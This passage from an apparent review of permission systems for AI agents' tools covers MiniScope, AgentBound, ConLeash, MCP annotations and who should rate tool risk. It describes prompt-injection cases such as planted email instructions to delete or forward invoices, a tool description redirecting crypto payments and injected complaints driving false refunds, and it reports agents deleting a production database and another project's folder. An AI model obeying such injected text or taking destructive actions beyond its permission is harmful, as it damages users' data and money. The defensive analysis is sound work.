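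Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use these scopes as ready-made approval classes for an agent's tools. Their system, also called MiniScope, stands between the agent and the user's accounts:

1. It takes from each service's public documentation a list of the functions that each scope allows.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one beneath another if the upper scope allows everything the lower one does and more.
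3. When the user makes a request, the agent submits the calls it plans to make. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them, where a scope's cost is the number of functions it allows.
4. If the user hasn't granted those scopes, MiniScope offers four choices modelled on phone prompts: allow once, allow for this session, always allow, or don't allow.
5. It checks every call against the granted scopes before passing it on. The agent never holds the user's real credentials.

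Each scope *s* has a variable *x*(*s*), which is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the sum of cost(*s*) × *x*(*s*) over all scopes, but each planned call must be allowed by at least one selected scope.

Suppose an invented calendar service has four scopes:

| Scope | Functions it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free times | Check free times | 1 |
| View events | Check free times, list events, open an event | 3 |
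| Edit events | Those three, plus add, move and delete an event | 6 |
| Full access | Those six, plus change settings and share the calendar | 8 |

The user asks the agent to move a meeting to Thursday at three if that time is free. The agent plans two calls, one to check free times and one to move an event. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would give Free times and Edit events, with a total weight of 7. Edit events alone covers both calls and has a weight of 6, so the solver selects only that scope. If the user approves it for the session and then asks what is happening on Friday, the agent can list the events without another prompt.

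An agent allowed to move items could also delete them, because the service put both actions in the same scope and MiniScope can't allow one without the other. Android's permission groups have the same weakness, but here the service decides what each scope includes, and the prompt at least describes the scope.

Google Calendar has 17 scopes for 37 functions, and 24 of those functions are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy, which is why MiniScope needs a solver. MiniScope measures a scope's sensitivity by counting the functions it allows, which is a crude way to judge risk. It ranks Google's scope for reading only public events as more sensitive than the scope for reading events in general, because the public-only scope allows more functions. Zhu and colleagues chose this measure for their experiments and say developers can substitute another.

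### How well did MiniScope work?

The researchers had a language model write requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared MiniScope with a simpler approach, in which a language model tries to pick the narrowest set of scopes from the same list. Commercial models matched the answer from MiniScope's solver in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly requested too much access.

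MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent took. Tasks that involved several services took an average of 5.2 seconds with MiniScope, 4.9 with no checks, and 20.5 when a language model chose the scopes.

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to find six connections across ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, requested scopes covering 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. Those scopes included permission to change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading. A connection's token can therefore allow much more than its tool list suggests.

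To estimate how often people would see a prompt, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests and four kinds of user, from one who always chose "Always allow" to one who always chose "Allow once". They report prompts for 18–60% of requests, depending on the user. The security argument assumes that users make sound decisions, but the studies of phone prompts give little reason to expect this.

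One of the paper's examples shows how much depends on the user. Someone asks the agent to answer an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope requests full access to Gmail, to "send and delete messages". An attentive user would notice that they never asked to delete anything, but a user in a hurry might see only that the agent needs Gmail to send a reply. A user who had already granted full access would see no prompt.

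### A manifest for tool servers

An MCP server running on the user's computer usually has all the rights of the program that started it, much as traditional desktop software has all the rights of its user. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts these servers the way Android restricts apps, with a manifest and a sandbox.

To build a vocabulary of permissions for agents, researchers collected 16 uses of agents from research papers and matched the actions involved to Android permissions. They then removed the permissions that made sense only on a phone and merged others. The vocabulary covers capabilities such as reading files, running commands and connecting to the network. A server's developer writes a manifest listing the capabilities the server needs.

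When the server runs, the user narrows each capability to something specific. For a server that reads documentation from the web, the manifest might request outgoing network access, and the user would approve one website, a choice Android's internet permission never offered. The sandbox then blocks everything else, and if the agent tries to add a capability that isn't in the manifest, AgentBound stops the server.

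The narrowing matters because users can learn little from the manifest alone. Among 296 popular MCP servers, 83% needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files, so a prompt that named only those capabilities would look much the same for most of them.

Few existing servers have such a manifest, so the researchers had language models write them from each server's code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers to check, but 74% of the developers didn't reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 manifests, of which developers accepted 17 and rejected four, a small sample for a general claim.

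A more detailed check gives the approach stronger support. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions agreed with them on 96.5% of 816 decisions. Many of those decisions were easy because few servers need, for example, a microphone. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most errors were omissions of a capability the server needed, which would break a function rather than expose data.

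In tests with malicious servers, the sandbox stopped a maps server that had secretly switched to another internet address. It couldn't stop a clock server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool, because the servers were allowed to take every action in that attack. The sandbox added about 0.6 milliseconds to an operation on a Mac and a fraction of a second to a server's startup.

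### The case against copying phones

Wu and colleagues argue that neither of Android's main ways of asking for permission suits an agent. Approval at installation depends on somebody knowing in advance what the software will need, but an agent works this out during the task, partly from what its tools return. Approval during use works when there are only a handful of requests, but an agent might need a dozen pieces of personal data to book one trip. Stopping for each one would remove most of the value of automation and teach people to approve without reading.

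They propose software that learns each user's preferences and answers for them. To see whether those preferences were predictable, they recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant, and kept the answers of 203. Participants decided on requests for data in areas such as travel, health and banking. They could choose to always share the data, never share it, or decide just this time and have the assistant ask again. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

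Participants were willing to share data permanently in 56% of entertainment requests but only 22% of financial ones. They were poor at spotting unnecessary requests, and nobody gave exactly the right permissions throughout. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it, and more than a third of the time even when they recognised that it didn't.

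The predictor combines a user's earlier answers with those of similar users, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Participants allowed 69% of the requests in the test data, so a program that approved everything would have been right that often, but it would have shared everything people wanted to withhold. The predictor shared 15.2% of what they wanted to withhold. With no earlier answers from a user, its accuracy was only 66.9%, and one to four answers raised it to 77.7%.

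Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the predictor was limited to high-confidence answers, but those covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest. The researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. That left out more than half of the answers, in which people asked the assistant to check again next time, and those are probably the decisions they found hardest.

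A deeper problem is that the predictor learns what people choose, including their mistakes. If someone routinely shares data an agent doesn't need, an accurate predictor will share it for them. Fixed defaults would not be an easy alternative, because few requests got the same verdict from everyone, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the same data. It seems more promising for the runtime to first remove data the task doesn't require, then use predictions only for what remains.

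### Approvals with a boundary

"Always allow" often covers a tool regardless of its inputs. A user who lets an agent search a folder of sales documents may also have let it search the rest of the computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that limits what a lasting approval covers. Its prompt might offer to allow searches of one file or of the whole sales folder. ConLeash prompts the user again if a later call reads from somewhere else, sends data to a new kind of destination, handles more sensitive data, or has a stronger effect, such as deleting instead of reading.

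Users can also state firm limits in plain language, such as never sending certain files outside the company. ConLeash turns these into rules that no later approval can override.

Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary tool-level prompts. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. Lasting approvals made up 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, but each lasting ConLeash approval had a boundary. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

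The sixteen volunteers liked narrower choices and used them, but they may not have chosen the right boundaries, and the sample is too small to tell how other people would behave. ConLeash also relies on a language model to classify each call, so an error could wrongly let a call through or cause a needless prompt.

The researchers then replayed 50 real work sessions containing 1,435 tool calls, of which, by their count, 291 went beyond what the user had previously approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, Claude Code's auto mode detected 6, and tool-level "Always allow" detected none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary to count the 291 calls, many of which may have been what the user wanted. Auto mode instead looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging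 to another, and auto mode treated this as an ordinary file operation.

### Which phone lessons carry over?

Android doesn't rely on apps to enforce their own permissions, and the same principle works for agents. Claude Code applies its permission rules outside the model, the operating system confines Codex, and MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. Unlike written instructions, these controls hold even if the model is misled. The ConLeash researchers cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its instructions prohibited destructive operations.

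Declaring needs in advance, as phone apps do, suits a tool server better than an agent, because a server's developer can list what the code requires, while an agent's needs change with each request. A server can still change after the user has approved it. Bühler and colleagues describe an attack in which a server works as expected at first, then alters a tool's description to mislead the model. A manifest limits the damage, because the altered server still can't reach files or websites outside its approved access.

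Asking on first use is the phone practice that suits agents least, because it relies on later requests resembling the first, which is less likely for an agent than for an app with fixed code. Pirch and colleagues point out that even a skill, a written description of how an agent should do a job, doesn't determine which tools the agent will call. The same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

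Some of the text an agent reads comes from strangers. Suppose a user watches an agent send several sensible replies to Priya, then chooses "Always allow" for the email tool. Later, a message arrives with hidden instructions to forward the user's invoices to an unknown address. The tool and its permission are the same as when the user approved them. MiniScope and AgentBound would allow the call if the approved access included sending email to any address. ConLeash would prompt the user again if the user had limited the approval to Priya.

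*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating an agent's permissions from the user's request, and keeping limits in force even if the agent changes its plan. An approval class can express an agent's permissions because it describes a tool. Whether a call fits the request depends on the call and its inputs, so each call has to be checked. Claude Code's classifier is meant to block calls that go beyond the request, but it is also a language model, and in Anthropic's test it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

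## Who should decide an agent tool's approval class?

Several parties could rate an agent's tool: its author, the service it acts on, the agent platform (the company that supplies the runtime), a store that lists it, the organisation whose staff use it, and the user. In MCP, the author rates the tool first, much as the developer who defines a custom permission does in Android.

### How authors rate their own tools

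An MCP server can attach annotations to a tool, which are optional labels that describe its behaviour. Four of them concern risk:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Value if the author omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | false |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they destroy something, or do they only add? | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | false |
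| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | true |

A post on tool annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026) calls their defaults deliberately cautious. A tool without annotations is assumed to be destructive and able to reach the outside world. Android does the opposite with custom permissions. If the developer forgets to set a level, any app can get the permission.

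An agent runtime could turn the hints into approval classes by running read-only tools automatically and asking the user before running destructive ones. But a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. When the project was considering annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how anyone would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer thought applications should ignore annotations from untrusted servers.

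The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each application decides which servers to trust, and most trust any server the user has installed.

### Missing and wrong labels

Many server authors leave the annotations out. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own computer and managed to start 195 of them. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. On each server that had tools, either all of them were annotated or none were. In an earlier sample of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so studies of popular servers probably understate the problem.

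*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counted 98,291 tools on remote servers and found no annotations on 26%. One publisher supplied 45% of those tools and set all four annotation fields on each. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools. By contrast, the 2024 study of Android custom permissions found that only about 3% had no level.

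Wrong labels are harder to count, because someone has to compare each label with the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an AI model to make this comparison for tools' written descriptions. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and 35% of servers had at least one mismatch. The most common kind was a description that promised something the tool couldn't do, which is mainly a nuisance. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the description left out side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Out-of-date documentation can cause this without any intent to deceive.

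A tool's author also has more reason than the developer of a custom permission to choose a low rating, because the author benefits when agents can call the tool without interruption.

### When each side leaves it to the other

Cautious defaults help only if applications act on them. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 kits for building agents). By default, 32 hosts had no approval step, made up of 16 applications and all 16 kits. In 39 of the 41, labelling a tool destructive made no difference.

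Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools that servers offer have no confirmation step of their own. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips confirmation by default because, according to its developers, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server requests confirmation before deleting a database, but deletes it anyway if the application can't pass the request on to the user.

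The researchers then paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing required a person's approval. The figure falls to 47.5% when seven closed-source products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, are included.

If every application asked for approval before using any tool without a safe label, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining tools could do lasting damage, but their developers had labelled them read-only or non-destructive. A few of those labels may be right, because AI models judged which tools were destructive and human checkers thought some of the actions were harmless. When the researchers added tools that their first search had missed, the share across all 41 hosts rose to at least 10.6%.

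The rule would also produce many more prompts. Among tools that looked risky but weren't, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People pay less attention to prompts as they get used to them, so somebody has to identify the harmless tools reliably enough to let them run without a prompt.

### Why Android's central list is hard to copy

Google can assign a permission level to reading contacts because Android controls the function that returns them and checks every app that calls it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with MCP, where each server defines and enforces its own authorisation rules. Some servers check nothing, others check once and reuse the result, and a few check each new caller.

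Many MCP servers use the kinds of functions that phones restrict through permissions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 servers. They found network functions in 1,438, system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237, and file functions in 613. These counts don't show misuse, since a weather tool, for example, has to use the network.

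A sandbox can restrict such functions, and a central list could cover them. But a tool that issues a refund and a tool that looks up an order may both work by sending a web request to the same payment service. The operating system would detect only two network connections, so the request that moves money can be identified only by the service or by someone who knows what its requests mean.

### What each party knows and wants

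| Who rates | Knows best | Gains from a low rating | Can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's author | What the code should do | More use of the tool | The code and its labels |
| Service behind the tool | What a request does to an account | More business through agents | Its own limits and the tool's credentials |
| Agent platform | What else the agent can reach | A smoother product | The class, for users of its own agent |
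| Store reviewer | How similar tools behave | A larger catalogue | The store listing |
| Deploying organisation | Its rules, staff and customers | Faster work | The class, for its own staff |
| User | What they want at that moment | Fewer interruptions | A single call, before it runs |

Everyone in the table has some reason to prefer a low rating, but a mistake doesn't harm them all. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop loses the money and the tool's author may lose nothing. The shop is therefore a better judge than the author of how much risk to accept, although it may never have seen the tool's code.

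Services already define scopes that agents can use as approval classes, but they often put mild and serious actions in the same scope. Tool authors can cause the same problem by combining actions in one tool. A tool that looks up, cancels and refunds orders has no suitable class, because asking every time would be tiresome and never asking would be reckless. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises Android developers to give AI models tools that each do one specific thing.

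Store reviewers can at least make tool authors fill in the labels. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* reports that missing labels account for 30% of rejections from its directory. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* go further by making the labels match what the tool does. A tool counts as destructive if it can cause an irreversible outcome in any of its modes, even indirectly. The author has to justify each label, but describing a tool as "functionally read-only" doesn't help if it is labeled otherwise.

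OpenAI also rechecks published tools periodically and holds back a changed definition until it passes automated checks. But OpenAI stores only the definition, and calls still go to the author's live server, so the author can change what a tool does without changing the definition that OpenAI checks.

### Rating a refund tool

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a division of labour. The tool's author proposes a class, the platform sets a minimum, the organisation may only make the class stricter, and the user decides individual cases within it. The strictest class that anyone has set applies. Nobody has tested this arrangement as a whole, but an example shows how it would work.

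Suppose a software company sells online shops a tool called `issue_refund`, which sends money through the shop's payment service. The company could propose in good faith that it run automatically, because MCP contrasts destructive changes with ones that only add something, and a refund adds a transaction and deletes nothing. OpenAI's reviewers would still call it destructive, because their definition includes transactions that can't be undone.

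The platform's minimum for any tool that moves money is "ask first", so the author's proposal has no effect. The shop then adds rules of its own:

| Refund | Author | Platform | Shop | Class in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 to the original card | Run automatically | Ask first | Ask first | Ask first |
| £400 to the original card | Run automatically | Ask first | Special authorisation | Special authorisation |
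| £40 to a different card | Run automatically | Ask first | Refuse | Refuse |

Here, special authorisation means a supervisor's approval. When a customer reports a broken kettle, the agent proposes a £40 refund, and the runtime shows a support worker the order, the amount and the card. The worker refuses because they remember that a colleague posted a replacement that morning, which no one who rated the tool in advance could have known.

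The platform has to recognise that the tool moves money without relying on the author's description. It could treat every new tool as "ask first" until someone other than the author has checked it. Review would then be needed only to lower a tool's class, for example if it only looks up orders.

An approval class can't deal with every way a refund can go wrong. Suppose the worker approves one, but the connection fails before the payment service's answer arrives. As Trofimov and Novikov explain, the runtime then has no safe guess, because trying again may pay the customer twice and assuming success may leave the customer with nothing. `idempotentHint` indicates whether repeating a call is safe, but MCP's annotations have no field for a key to identify a repeat, or for a way to check whether the first attempt worked. The payment service therefore needs to reject duplicates itself, and the worker's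 approval should cover one refund, however many calls it takes.

The payment service should also check the amount and the original payment, whatever the agent requests. Google gives app developers similar advice about the services behind their tools. Such a service currently has no way to check whether a person has approved the call. If it refused every call that it couldn't confirm with the user, it would block many that someone had already approved. Yao and colleagues suggest that applications declare when they obtain human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only when nobody has been asked, though it would still have to rely on the declaration being true.

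### Objections

A platform that sets minimum approval classes could use them against competitors, for example by letting its own refund tool run with fewer prompts than a rival's. It should therefore publish the minimum class for each type of effect, such as moving money or deleting data, and apply these minimums to its own tools. Anthropic says its directory already has one review process for everyone. Tool authors also need a way to challenge a rating. OpenAI accepts appeals, but it hears them itself and reserves the right to remove a plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice".

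An outside body would be fairer, but a suitable one doesn't seem to exist yet. MCP has a group that considers new annotations, with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic. These companies build both agents and tools, so they have the expertise but also a conflict of interest.

Review can be slow as well. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a fourth rejection, after waiting one to two weeks each time. The rejection notice cited a problem with a tool's annotation but didn't identify the tool. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but OpenAI declines to estimate review times. A delay would matter less under the division of labour above, because a new tool could work straight away with approval prompts. Updates needn't interrupt a tool either, since OpenAI keeps the old definition in use while it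 checks the new one, and it checks each tool separately.

The objection that risk depends on circumstances is harder to answer. Model Context Protocol's post points out that the danger of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent also reads text from strangers and can send data out, hidden instructions in that text could make it leak the user's messages. No author or reviewer can predict which tools a user will combine, but the platform can detect the combination. It should then raise the tool's approval class for that session.

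Circumstances can also make a strict approval class pointless. A sole trader who gives fifty £3 refunds a day knows they are routine, and after a week of prompts will probably approve a £300 refund just as quickly. The platform could accept a limited approval in advance, say up to £5 each and £200 a day, to the original card only. The trader would still make the decision, and the limits would cap the loss from a bad one. Letting traders switch off the minimum entirely would be riskier, because a scammer could talk them into it, as has happened with Android's settings.

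### Changing a class after an incident

Suppose someone hides instructions in complaint messages, the agent proposes dozens of false refunds, and busy staff approve them. The shop can immediately set the tool to "refuse" for its own staff. The payment service can cancel the tool's credentials, which also protects shops whose agents have no approval step. The platform can raise its minimum approval class for everyone who uses its agent. The store can suspend the tool's listing while the author repairs it.

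When the platform raises a tool's approval class, it should also cancel any lasting approvals that users gave under the old class. Otherwise the tool could keep its access, as apps on Android did after the definition of a custom permission had changed.

Restricting a tool should be faster than lifting the restriction. Any of these parties should be able to restrict the tool on suspicion, within its own area. Only the party that imposed a restriction should lift it, after testing the repaired tool against the original attack. Each emergency restriction also needs a stated reason and a review date, or an innocent author could be stuck with it indefinitely.

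A platform could change a tool's approval class much faster than phone permissions changed, since some of those changes took years and then applied to an app only after its developer raised its target version. But a change on one platform wouldn't reach the tool's users on other platforms, so the store or the tool's author would have to alert them.

The shop also needs to find out why the refunds went through. If staff saw a prompt that left out the order details, a stricter class would show a supervisor the same incomplete prompt. If the shop's application had no approval step, a new class would change nothing until someone added that step.
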